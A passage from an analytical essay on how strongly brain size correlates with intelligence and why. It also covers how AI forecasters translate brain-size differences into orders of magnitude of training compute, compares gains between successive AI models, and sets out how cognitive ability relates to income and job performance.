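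| Pietschnig and colleagues, 2022 | 23,403 (healthy) | 0.24, or 0.29 corrected |

Recent papers still use similar figures. Lee and Morris (2025), in a review of genetic research on intelligence, give a correlation of about 0.25. *Plasma metabolites in early adulthood are associated with midlife cognitive performance* gives a lower estimate of 0.12, but it treats brain volume mainly as a sign of how much tissue people have lost. For healthy people taking a good test, a correlation between 0.25 and 0.30 seems most likely.

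### What a correlation of 0.24 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one trait that is associated with variance in the other. Multiplying the correlation by 15 gives the average difference in IQ between people whose brain volumes differ by one SD. The table also compares people one SD above average in brain volume with people one SD below, and shows how much their IQ distributions overlap. The last column gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain has the higher IQ.

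| Correlation | Shared variance | IQ points per SD of volume | Overlap of IQ distributions | Larger brain has higher IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 3.0 | 84% | 56% |
| 0.24 | 6% | 3.6 | 80% | 58% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 4.5 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 6.0 | 66% | 63% |

At a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one SD larger have IQs 3.6 points higher on average. This difference is easy to confuse with the variance that brain size and IQ share, which is about 6%. Pietschnig and colleagues write that the correlation accounts for 0.9 points of the difference between two people whose IQs are 10 points apart. They seem to have taken 6% of 15 points, when 6% of the 10-point difference would be 0.6.

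Brain volume varies little among people. In Cox and colleagues' sample, the average was 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation (SD) of 9.5% of the mean. Excluding the average difference between men and women, the SD is about 8%. Someone two SDs above the average for their sex therefore has a brain only about 37% larger than someone two SDs below it.

A correlation can therefore be weak even when the return on size is fairly steep. If a brain 8% larger is associated with 3.6 more IQ points, one 10% larger is associated with about 4.6. In the UK Biobank results, the same 10% difference is associated with about 3 points on Nave and colleagues' short test and 5 on Cox and colleagues' measure of g. Brain size explains little of the variation in IQ partly because people's brains are so similar in size, and partly because many other things affect IQ. We can't conclude from a correlation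 of 0.24 that a much larger brain would add little.

### Does a larger brain cause higher scores?

The 3 to 5 points are the effect of brain size only if nothing else, such as childhood nutrition, produces the correlation. Choice of partner could also link brain size and intelligence. If people with high IQs tended to have children with large-headed people, their descendants would inherit genes for both, even if head size had no effect on intelligence.

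Comparing siblings helps rule these explanations out, because siblings grow up in the same family. Each child also receives a random half of each parent's genes, so a sibling who inherits a gene for a larger brain is no more likely than the others to inherit an unrelated gene for a higher IQ. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier studies with fewer than 100 participants found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher.

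Those studies were too small to be informative. If the true correlation within families is 0.2, a study of 50 sibling pairs has only about a 30% chance of detecting it. Lee and Morris report that Lee and colleagues found clear correlations within families in larger samples, using both MRI volumes and head circumference. Family income and choice of partner are therefore unlikely to explain the whole correlation, but an infection or injury that affects only one sibling could still contribute to it.

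Genetic studies provide a further test of whether brain size affects intelligence. If it does, any gene variant that enlarges the brain should also tend to raise IQ, but a variant that raises IQ need not enlarge the brain, since it might act through the connections between neurons instead. Lee and Morris describe a study that found this pattern. The 24 variants most strongly linked to brain volume all affected IQ in the same direction, which would happen by chance about one time in 17 million. Of the 243 variants most strongly linked to IQ, only 62% affected brain volume in the same direction. Lee and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry using years of education instead of IQ.

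The pattern weakens in larger genetic studies, which add variants with smaller effects on brain size. Lee and Morris suggest that brain volume may be a proxy for the true cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions. They still think the association is probably causal.

A related method, Mendelian randomization, uses gene variants to estimate how much brain size affects intelligence. It assumes that the variants affect intelligence only through brain size. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* estimates the effect of the volume inside the skull on cognitive ability at 0.22, which is close to the ordinary correlation but imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.11 to 0.33. The study also found evidence that ability affects brain structure, perhaps because people who do well on tests stay in education longer or look after their health better. The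 genetic evidence on head size is still limited. *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume* studied 79,174 people and found 64 variants, which together explain only 5% of the differences in head size.

Better health or nutrition in childhood may explain part of the correlation. *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background* notes that head size depends on the resources available during growth. However, in its sample of children educated under the Soviet regime, head size predicted education even after the researchers accounted for height and social position. In *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, genetic variants that enlarge an infant's head were associated with higher intelligence scores, but variants for birth weight and length were not. If general growth were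 responsible, all three sets of variants should have been associated with intelligence.

Ageing probably doesn't explain the correlation between brain size and IQ. Brains shrink and test scores fall in old age, which would produce a correlation among older adults even if brain size had been unrelated to intelligence earlier in life. But Pietschnig and colleagues found the same correlation, 0.24, in healthy children and healthy adults. The volume inside the skull, which stays the same when the brain shrinks, predicted IQ at least as well as brain volume.

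Brain size therefore probably has some effect on intelligence. The effect could be smaller than the correlation suggests, because the studies can't control for every other influence. Lee and colleagues think their results are a reason to take seriously the idea that human brains evolved to be larger because natural selection favoured general intelligence. The results are compatible with that idea but don't test it.

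### Men, women and body size

Men's brains are on average about 11% (1.41 SDs) larger than women's, yet there is little or no difference in average intelligence. Within each sex, people whose brains are one SD larger score 3.6 IQ points higher on average. If the same relationship applied between the sexes, men would score about 5 points higher than women. Deary and colleagues think that other aspects of the brain's structure, function and connections probably compensate for the difference in size.

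Body size is another possible explanation, since men are larger and some brain tissue serves the body. If this tissue made brain volume a poor guide to ability, controlling for height should strengthen the correlation between brain volume and test scores. In Nave and colleagues' data, it instead lowered the correlation from 0.21 to 0.19. This isn't decisive, because taller people also scored slightly higher than shorter people with the same brain volume. Good childhood conditions may explain this by raising both height and scores.

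Brain volume also predicts intelligence about equally well in both sexes. Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 in both healthy men and healthy women. However, *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* reports a significant correlation among women in every cohort but no significant correlation among men in two of them.

The comparison between men and women shows that differences in organisation can offset an 11% difference in brain volume, but extra volume may still help when organisation stays the same.

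### From volume to neurons

Brain scans measure volume, not the number of neurons. In *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997) used stereology to count neurons in 94 brains from the general Danish population. They found an average of 19 billion neocortical neurons in women and 23 billion in men.

Men therefore had about 21% more neurons in brains only about 11% larger. The rule relating brain mass to neuron number across primate species would predict about 10% more. Other counts also show a large gap. In a sample of 31 brains, *Neocortical glial cell numbers in human brains* (2008) found 19% more neocortical neurons in men. *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers* used the isotropic fractionator on the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and found 34% more neurons in men. Counting neurons instead of measuring volume thus makes the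 lack of a matching difference in average intelligence even more puzzling.

Among people of the same sex, the number of neurons may increase less than proportionally with brain volume. Peters (1998) cites evidence that heavier people have heavier brains, while Pakkenberg and Gundersen found that body size had no effect on the number of neurons. If both findings are right, the extra brain tissue in larger people contains few or no extra neurons. Goriely compared five women's brains and found no clear relation between mass and number of neurons, which is consistent with this, but the sample is far too small to confirm it.

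Pietschnig and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons is unlikely to explain differences in intelligence, because brain volume correlates only modestly with IQ (0.24). This doesn't follow if volume is a poor guide to neuron number. Suppose that volume and neuron number correlate at 0.6, and that volume is linked to IQ only because larger brains have more neurons. The correlation between neuron number and IQ would then be 0.24/0.6, or 0.4. Testing this would take neuron counts and IQ scores from the same people, and anatomists can only count neurons after death.

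Parts of the brain other than neurons also vary. *Aging and the human neocortex* estimates that the neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses, or roughly 7,000 for each neuron in the Danish sample. It adds that nobody knows what the differences in neuron number between the sexes, or between younger and older people, mean for how the brain works.

### What else distinguishes brains

If brain volume explains 6–9% of the differences in intelligence, other factors must explain more than 90%. The link between volume and intelligence is stronger for some regions than others. Cox and colleagues found that g correlated at about 0.25 with the volume of the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. That is almost as strong as the correlation for the whole brain. Correlations were 0.17 to 0.22 for parts of the frontal lobes, but 0.10 or less for the parietal regions, towards the back of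 the head. The low parietal correlations were unexpected, because an influential theory holds that intelligence depends on a network linking the frontal and parietal lobes.

The surface area of the cortex seems to matter more for intelligence than its thickness. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* cites evidence that total surface area accounts for most of the relationship between brain volume and intelligence, and that the relationship is largely genetic.

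Brain volume combined with other brain measurements can predict intelligence better than volume alone. In *Beyond a bigger brain*, a 2015 study of people aged about 73, volume alone explained about 12% of the differences in g. Adding measures of white matter and of damage linked to ageing raised this to as much as 21%.

Cox and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis in the UK Biobank. The combined measures explained 13.6% of the differences in g in the older half of the sample, but only 5.4% in the younger half. The younger half's figure is hard to interpret because total brain volume alone explained 8.2% in the same people. The combined measures included grey and white matter volumes, which add up to total brain volume, so they should have explained at least as much. The discrepancy probably reflects how the statistical model handled overlapping measures, and the exact percentages may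 be unreliable. Even so, the older participants' results suggest that brain scans predict g partly because they show how well a brain has aged, and that part of the prediction reveals little about the benefit of building a larger brain.

Scans also partly show how the brain is connected. Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, reports that measures of the whole network's efficiency did not predict g, but the connection patterns of individual regions did. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists identify a crucial brain feature connecting genetics to intelligence*, describes a study of neurites, the branches that neurons use to send and receive signals. People with higher genetic scores for intelligence tended to have more densely packed neurites in certain connections, and this density may partly explain differences in g.

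The most direct evidence about individual cells comes from brain surgery. Surgeons sometimes have to remove healthy cortex to reach diseased tissue underneath, and the neurons in the removed cortex stay alive long enough for researchers to record from them. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) compared neurons from the temporal lobe with the patients' IQ scores. Patients with higher IQs had neurons with larger and more complex dendrites. Their neurons' electrical pulses also slowed less during repeated firing.

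Goriounova and colleagues used computer models to show how the two properties might work together. A neuron with larger dendrites produces faster pulses, which let it follow the timing of incoming signals more precisely and could let it pass on more information. The experiment can't show that such neurons make people more intelligent, because a lifetime of learning might also change dendrites, and the patients all had a brain disease. But it suggests that people differ in what each neuron can do as well as in how many neurons they have.

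In that case, part of the correlation with brain volume could come from larger neurons rather than more neurons, since larger dendrites take up more space. Faster pulses could improve performance without a larger brain.

### Exceptional brains

Albert Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams, slightly less than average for a man. The novelist Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in 1921, had a brain of only about 1,000 grams, while the novelist Ivan Turgenev's weighed about 2,000. People often cite such cases to show that brain size doesn't matter.

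Highly intelligent people with small brains, such as Einstein and Anatole France, are what a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and intelligence would lead us to expect. People with an IQ of 160 are four standard deviations above average, but their brains should average only about one standard deviation above, or 7–8% larger than normal. About one in six of them would have a smaller brain than average. Einstein and France also died at 76 and 80, after their brains had probably shrunk.

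Some people function well with far less brain tissue than normal. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by removing or disconnecting one half of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that includes the cortex. Many of these children learn to walk and talk, and a few score in the normal range on IQ tests, though most score well below average. In 2007 French doctors described a married civil servant with two children and an IQ of 75 whose skull was mostly full of fluid.

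These cases are less surprising than they first appear. Losing nearly half the brain would put someone about six SDs below average in volume. At 3.6 IQ points per SD, that predicts a loss of about 22 points, which would leave some people in the normal range. But we have no reason to assume the relationship stays linear that far outside the data, and disease and surgery change more than the brain's size. A child's remaining hemisphere can take over some of the lost functions, and the fluid in the civil servant's skull may have compressed brain tissue as well as destroying some of it. Doctors are also more likely to publish a remarkable recovery than an ordinary one.

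Unusually large brains aren't always an advantage. Medical Xpress' *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* (2015) reports that people with megalencephaly, a condition in which the brain grows abnormally large, typically score below average. Their brains have developed abnormally, so they don't show what a healthy brain of that size could do. But even among UK Biobank volunteers, Nave and colleagues found that the relationship between brain volume and test scores seemed weaker or absent for the largest and smallest brains. Few people have brains of those sizes, so it is unclear whether the return on size really declines there.

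## Converting brain differences into amounts of computing power

Several AI forecasters have used the link between brain size and IQ to estimate how much computing power separates less able people from the most able. They assume that making an artificial network 10% larger adds as much ability as making a brain 10% larger. They then extrapolate to size differences far greater than any found among people. Most published estimates fall between 0.5 and 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training computation, but other reasonable assumptions give as many as 4.

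### From IQ points to the effective FLOP gap

Forecasters count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines the effective FLOP gap between two AI systems as how many times more FLOP the stronger system would take to train than the weaker one, if algorithms stayed at their 2020 level. Davidson wants to know the gap between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

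One of his estimates comes from differences between people, and he credits most of the reasoning to Christiano. It has four steps:

1. A brain with 10% more volume may bring about 4.5 more IQ points.
2. Computation rises in proportion to brain volume, and an AI model gains as much from a 10% increase in size as a brain does.
3. A tenfold increase equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, since ln(10)/ln(1.1) is 24.2. At 4.5 points each, they add about 110 IQ points.
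4. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times the training data, so training it takes 100 times the computation, or two OOMs.

Davidson thinks that going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would be enough to cross the gap, which makes the gap two orders of magnitude (OOMs) wide. He then considers two changes to this estimate, each of which halves the number of OOMs. First, people with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from, so a brain ten times larger would use only ten times the computation while learning. Second, going from an IQ of 70 to 125 may be enough. With both changes, the gap is half an OOM.

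The figure of 4.5 points is near the top of the 3 to 5 points that the UK Biobank results suggest. At 3 points, a tenfold increase in size would add only about 72 points, and going from an IQ of 45 to 155 would take three OOMs of training computation. Davidson also mentions a reason for a higher figure, though he leaves it out of his estimate to be cautious. In the Danish brains that Pakkenberg and Gundersen studied, an 85% increase in volume came with only 61% more neurons. If the number of neurons is what matters, 10% more neurons corresponds to 13% more volume, and so to 5.8 IQ points.

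Davidson gets a wider range from comparisons between species. The difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains corresponds to about one order of magnitude (OOM) of training computation, or up to two if human brains also use their computation about three times as efficiently. For rats, he puts the difference in the brain's computation at three OOMs after allowing for efficiency, which gives a gap of four to six OOMs in training computation. This assumes that rats could do 20% of human cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

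Neither comparison has much influence on Davidson's forecast. He gives each of eight considerations a weight from 1 to 5, with 3 for differences between people and 2 for differences between species. Evidence from AI itself, such as how widely tasks differ in the computation they need, mostly points to a gap of about five OOMs. The weighted average of his five numerical estimates is 4.2 OOMs, close to his final best guess of four. Without the two brain comparisons, the average would be five.

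He discounts the brain comparisons because AI is much better at some tasks than others. Someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, but a calculator can. Scott Alexander similarly points out on Astral Codex Ten that AI could already write coherent, correctly spelled essays, which some people can't, when it still seemed far from doing 20% of jobs.

### Two calculations with the same formula

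Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in 2025 how many standard deviations (SDs) of ability each tenfold increase in computation adds. He assumed that brain size and IQ correlate at 0.3 and that one SD of brain size is a difference of 12%. A tenfold increase in brain size is then about 20 SDs, since ln(10)/ln(1.12) is 20.3. Each SD adds 0.3 SDs of IQ, so someone with a brain ten times larger would score about 6 SDs, or 90 points, higher.

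That means 6 SDs per OOM if training computation rises in proportion to brain size. If a larger brain is instead like a larger AI model trained on proportionally more data, the tenfold increase in brain size is two OOMs of training computation, and the gain is 3 SDs per OOM.

Greenblatt also considers whether synapses increase faster than brain volume. If they increase with the square of volume, each tenfold increase in synapses adds 3 SDs. For a case halfway between proportional and square, he gives 5 SDs, but his inputs give 4. A brain one SD (12%) larger would have 19% more synapses, so a tenfold increase in synapses would take 13 SDs of brain size, and 13 × 0.3 is about 4. Karbowski's estimate of how synapses increase with neuron number supports a much smaller correction, from 6 SDs to about 5.5.

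In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, the pseudonymous forum writer tickybob (2025) starts with the most able person in a population of ten billion, who would be about 6.5 SDs above the median on a bell curve. Estimates of the SD in cortical neuron count between people range from 10% to 17%, and tickybob uses 17%. Brain size accounts for 5–15% of the variance in intelligence, and tickybob uses 5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22.

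If neuron number accounted for all the differences in intelligence, it would have to vary 1/0.22, or about 4.5, times as much as it does. One SD would then be 76% of the median instead of 17%, and the most able person would have 1 + 6.5 × 0.76, or about 5.9, times the median number of "effective neurons". An artificial network six times larger needs about 36 times the training computation, or 1.5 OOMs more.

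Both calculations rest on the same quantity. If s is one SD of brain size, as a fraction of the average, and r is the correlation with intelligence, then:

increase in size needed for one SD of intelligence = s/r

For Greenblatt this is 0.12/0.3, or 40%, and for tickybob it is 0.17/0.22, or 76%. Their inputs also give a value for α in the formula A = α·ln N, where A is ability in IQ points and N is now brain size or the number of neurons:

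α = 15r/ln(1 + s)

| Inputs | s | r | α | IQ gain from a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 4.5 points per 10% | – | 47 | 7.2 SDs |
| Greenblatt | 12% | 0.30 | 40 | 6.1 SDs |
| tickybob | 17% | 0.22 | 21 | 3.3 SDs |
| UK Biobank (Cox and colleagues) | 9.5% | 0.28 | 46 | 7.1 SDs |

Each doubling of size adds about 33 IQ points if α is 47 and about 15 if α is 21.

Tickybob's α is low partly because it combines an SD for neuron counts (17%) with the share of variance explained by brain volume (5%). Davidson cites a correlation of 0.71 between neuron count and brain volume in the Danish sample. If volume is linked to intelligence only because larger brains have more neurons, neuron count should correlate with intelligence at 0.22/0.71, or about 0.31. That raises α to 30 and lowers tickybob's answer from 5.9 times the neurons to about 4.5 times.

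### Adding or multiplying

Greenblatt's method and tickybob's also differ in how they extend s/r to large differences. Tickybob adds the same number of neurons for every SD of intelligence, so returns per neuron are constant. Greenblatt multiplies by the same factor each time, so returns per neuron diminish. For someone z SDs above the median, the size needed, as a multiple of the median, is:

if effects add: N = 1 + z·s/r

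if effects multiply: N = (1 + s)^(z/r)

For a person 6.5 SDs above the median, this choice matters more than either input. The last column assumes that training computation rises with the square of size. Its values would be half as large if training computation rose only in proportion to size.

| Inputs | Size if effects add | Size if effects multiply | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| tickybob | 5.9 times | 96 times | 1.5–4.0 OOMs |
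| Greenblatt | 3.6 times | 12 times | 1.1–2.1 OOMs |
| UK Biobank | 3.2 times | 8.2 times | 1.0–1.8 OOMs |

Brain data can't show which formula is right, because the two give nearly the same results across the range of human brain sizes. With Greenblatt's inputs, a brain two SDs above average in size is 24% larger than average if we add and 25% larger if we multiply.

But adding fails at the low end of the scale. With tickybob's inputs, the roughly 9% of people more than 1.3 SDs below the median would have a negative number of effective neurons. Multiplying avoids this problem, but it could still be inaccurate 6.5 SDs above the median.

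Commenters on tickybob's essay disagree about the same choice. One suggests that insulation of nerve fibres, synapses per neuron, brain volume and other factors might multiply together, so that a very low value for any one of them would severely impair the whole brain. The distribution of effective neurons would then have a long upper tail instead of a bell shape. Tickybob replies that intelligence scores do form a bell curve, and that the genetic evidence fits many small effects that add up. Another commenter points out that test publishers adjust the scores to produce that curve, which makes the first argument weak. The genetic evidence has a similar limitation because researchers look for effects on those same scores, and effects that add on the IQ scale could still multiply on a scale of effective neurons.

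### Gains from one AI model to the next

AI systems now provide more direct evidence than brains do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that older forecasts based on the brain's total computing power have a surprisingly good record, but it prefers to extrapolate from AI performance on benchmarks. It also reports that Davidson's model, which originally predicted that AI would be able to do all cognitive tasks by 2040, gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Computing power and algorithms had improved faster than he expected. He misjudged how quickly AI would cross the gap, which doesn't show that his estimate of the gap's size was wrong.

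Greenblatt compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that many people have taken. GPT-4 scored higher by the following amounts, measured in SDs of human scores:

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| SAT (US university admission) | 0.5 SDs |
| GRE, quantitative (graduate admission) | 1.0 SDs |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 SDs |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 SDs |
| AP calculus (advanced school course) | 1.9 SDs |

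The average lead is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute, so the gain was roughly 1 SD per order of magnitude. People who take the LSAT or GRE probably vary less in ability than the whole population, so 1 SD on these exams may correspond to less than 15 IQ points.

Greenblatt found similar gains in competitive programming and a school mathematics contest, where OpenAI's reasoning models improved by about 1 SD from o1-preview to o1 and again from o1 to o3. He thinks each step took about ten times the effective compute in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at problems. If reinforcement learning was only a small part of total compute, the total grew less than tenfold, and the gain per OOM of total compute was larger.

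Game-playing systems have improved faster. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to above the best. Greenblatt estimates this gain at 1.9 SDs for slightly less than three times the computation, or about 4 SDs per OOM. He doesn't fully trust the figure, because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. Davidson estimates that going from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world takes one to three OOMs.

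In 2026 several projects compared AI systems with people, though none measured SDs per OOM directly. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes a website that estimates that the leading models gained roughly 60 IQ points over 30 months. That is 4 SDs, or 1.6 SDs a year. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or 1.2 OOMs, which would make the gain about 1.3 SDs per OOM.

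*What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* converts results in mathematics competitions into IQ equivalents, based on how few Americans reach each level. OpenAI's o1 reached 144 in 2024. In July 2026 AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to 177. That is a gain of 2.2 SDs in about two years, or roughly 1 SD per OOM at the same growth rate. But AlphaProof, a specialized mathematics system, had already reached 170 in 2024, so the rate depends heavily on which systems we compare. A perfect score also sets only a lower limit on ability.

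Converting years into OOMs adds a large error to both estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 2 to 400 each year, with a median of about 10. If better algorithms were the only source of growth in effective compute, a gain of 1.6 SDs a year could be anywhere from 0.6 to 5 SDs per OOM. Larger training runs also add OOMs each year, and counting them would lower both ends of this range.

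An index that scores people and AI systems on one scale could reduce the guesswork. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does this by including several levels of human performance, but it leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy. That omission probably makes AI look stronger relative to people than it would on a broader set of tasks.

### Why brains seem to gain more from size

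Greenblatt's calculation from brains gives 6 standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude (OOM), while comparing successive AI models suggests about 1. Part of this difference arises because the brain figure is per OOM of brain size and the AI figure is per OOM of training computation. A brain ten times larger does ten times as much computation at every moment. When training computation increases tenfold, the model usually becomes only about three times larger, because the rest of the increase is used to process more data. An AI gain of 1 SD per OOM of training computation is therefore about 2 SDs per OOM of model size. Greenblatt lowers his brain estimate to 4 or 5 SDs per OOM for this reason.

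AI models can also use more computation at runtime without being larger, by reasoning for longer before they answer. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on an index of many benchmarks compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This fits the idea that runtime computation matters, although developers also train reasoning models differently.

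Brain size may also be a sign of general good health. Greenblatt suggests that ageing or harmful mutations could shrink the brain and also lower IQ in other ways. The correlation is equally strong in children, which rules out ageing as the main explanation, but mutations are harder to rule out because even siblings inherit different ones.

Greenblatt's figure for a tenfold increase in size falls from 6 SDs to 4.5, with a range of 2.2 to 6.7, if we use the genetic estimate of the effect of head size, 0.22, instead of 0.3. The AI figure on the same basis is about 2, so the sixfold difference shrinks to about twofold, and the lowest plausible estimate for brains is close to the AI figure.

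The remaining difference is harder to explain because human childhood has a fixed length, so a person with a larger brain has no more experience to learn from. AI developers can increase data and model size together, so they should get more from each order of magnitude of training computation than brains do. Greenblatt therefore treats fixed data as a reason why 6 standard deviations could be too low. When he halves the figure to 3 in an alternative calculation, he in effect assumes that the larger brain received ten times the data.

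A more serious problem is that the calculations go far beyond the observed range. People two SDs above the average brain size for their sex have brains 37% larger than people two SDs below it. That difference is only 0.14 OOMs, so an estimate for a full OOM extrapolates to a range about seven times as wide. If the curve flattens outside the normal range, as Nave and colleagues' results weakly suggest, a tenfold increase could add much less than these calculations assume, even if they are right about the first few per cent of extra size.

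If we also extend the curve downwards, with an α between 40 and 47, a person with a chimpanzee-sized brain would have an IQ of about 45 to 55. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of that size and made sophisticated tools, which suggests that the loss in IQ might be smaller. But we can't measure the IQ of an extinct species, and its brain may have been organised differently from ours.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suspects that differences in intelligence between people mostly have little to do with scale. Harmful mutations might instead make signals in the brain noisier. Noise would disrupt a long chain of reasoning more than object recognition, and it could explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster. A commenter on tickybob's essay points to connections instead, noting that a language model can do nothing useful until it is trained, even though training doesn't change its number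 of artificial neurons.

Both suggestions fit the finding that brain volume accounts for only 6–9% of the differences in intelligence. They don't undermine Greenblatt's 6 SDs per OOM, because r already measures only the part of intelligence linked to size, but they do affect estimates of how much computation spans the human range. Tickybob's 1.5 OOMs is the amount of scaling needed to match the most able person if developers improve nothing else. If that person's advantage comes mainly from less noise or better connections, the equivalent for AI is a better algorithm or better training, and developers could cross the human range without building larger models.

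## Cognitive ability and real-world results

People with higher cognitive test scores tend to earn more, do better at work and make more discoveries. Only some of these gains indicate what a society would get from more ability. If everyone in a country became one standard deviation more able, the top 1% of earners would still be 1% of earners, but the number of inventions would probably rise. Inventions and proofs are absolute outcomes because one person's output doesn't have to reduce anyone else's, unlike a relative outcome such as rank, where one person can move up only if someone else moves down.

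Wages are a mixture of the two. An employer may pay an engineer more because she designs better bridges, or because she narrowly beat another good candidate to a well-paid job. Wages can also rise without any rise in ability. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* used Swedish ability tests and US data to study the surge in financial-sector pay. It found no improvement in workers' talent, on average or at the top, and concluded that they were capturing rents, meaning pay above what their skills would earn elsewhere.

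Research is also partly competitive. If two teams are racing to the same result and one wins by a month, the winner gets nearly all the credit, but society gets the result only a month sooner. Yudkowsky's scenario for k below one is an extreme version, in which the easy discoveries are gone and millions of von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one would. More able scientists could therefore publish far more than their colleagues even if adding many more such scientists would benefit society little.

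### Income, occupation and wealth

In a 2007 analysis, the sociologist Tarmo Strenze combined studies that tested people's intelligence when most of them were under 25 and recorded their education, job or income at least three years later. He found correlations with intelligence of 0.56 for education, 0.43 for occupation and 0.20 for income (reprinted in Strenze, 2015, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*). Parental income predicted people's own income about as well as intelligence did, also with a correlation of 0.20.

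A correlation doesn't tell us how much more an abler person earns. For that we need β, the rise in the natural logarithm of an outcome for each SD of ability:

β = r·σ

Here r is the correlation between ability and the logarithm of the outcome, and σ is the SD of that logarithm. If σ is 0.7, a plausible figure for annual income, Strenze's correlation gives a β of 0.14. A person one SD higher in ability then earns about 15% more.

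In *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, Zagorsky (2007) used a survey that had followed 7,403 Americans since 1979. He found that each IQ point added $234 to $616 a year to income, depending on which other factors he held constant. That is about $3,500 to $9,200 per standard deviation, or 8–21% for someone earning $45,000. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?* puts the raw correlation between test scores and income at 0.30.

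Zagorsky found no clear relationship between IQ and wealth. He suspected that people with high IQs save less of what they earn, but he couldn't confirm this from the survey. Financial trouble didn't rise or fall steadily with IQ. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that 7.7% of people with IQs of 75 or below had reached their credit card limits, compared with 12.1% at an IQ of 90 and 5.4% at 115. Lenders may give the lowest scorers less credit to use up. Wealth also depends on inheritance, marriage and house prices, so it is a poor measure of what ability produces.

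The wage gain from higher ability differs greatly between countries. In 2013 the economist Eric Hanushek and colleagues compared adults in 22 countries and found that one SD of numeracy was associated with 18% higher wages on average. The figure was 28% in the United States but only 12–15% in the Nordic countries. Higher ability is unlikely to raise an American's output by twice as much as a Norwegian's. Unions and pay agreements that narrow wage differences probably explain much of the gap, so β for wages depends on how a country sets pay as well as on what ability adds to output.

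### Performance at work

Job performance is closer to an absolute outcome than pay is. For decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general ability tests and later job performance, which psychologists call the tests' validity, was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*.

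They objected to how earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction. When a company hires only high scorers, its staff vary less in ability than its applicants did. Researchers had measured this narrowing in studies that tested applicants before hiring, then applied the same correction to studies of existing employees. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80% of studies tested existing employees. Most of those employees had not been hired using the test being studied, so their scores had probably narrowed little. If the standard deviation among staff is 67% of that among applicants, as Hunter had assumed, the correction raises a correlation of 0.31 to 0.44.

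*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) lowered the estimate again, to a validity of 0.22 in studies from this century.

Most of these studies measure performance by asking supervisors to rate their staff. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that such ratings miss much of what ability contributes. In one set of older studies, ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which workers carried out parts of their job while someone scored them. They also note that reasoning tests predict how accurately people fire a handgun at a still target, with a validity of 0.27, and find it hard to believe that reasoning matters more for shooting than for work in general.

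The objection is reasonable, but hands-on tests have the opposite bias. They measure what people can do when someone is watching and leave out effort, reliability and how well people work with others. The dispute continues with *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

To turn validity into output, we also need to know how much workers differ. In 1990 Hunter, Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated that one SD of output was 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in complex ones. Multiplying these figures by the validity gives the extra output from one SD of ability:

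| Validity | Simple jobs | Moderately complex jobs | Complex jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 4% | 7% | 11% |
| 0.31 | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.51 | 10% | 16% | 24% |

The table uses the same validity for all three kinds of job. Schmidt and Hunter found that ability matters more in complex work, so the real differences between the columns would be larger than those shown.

### Is there a plateau among top earners?

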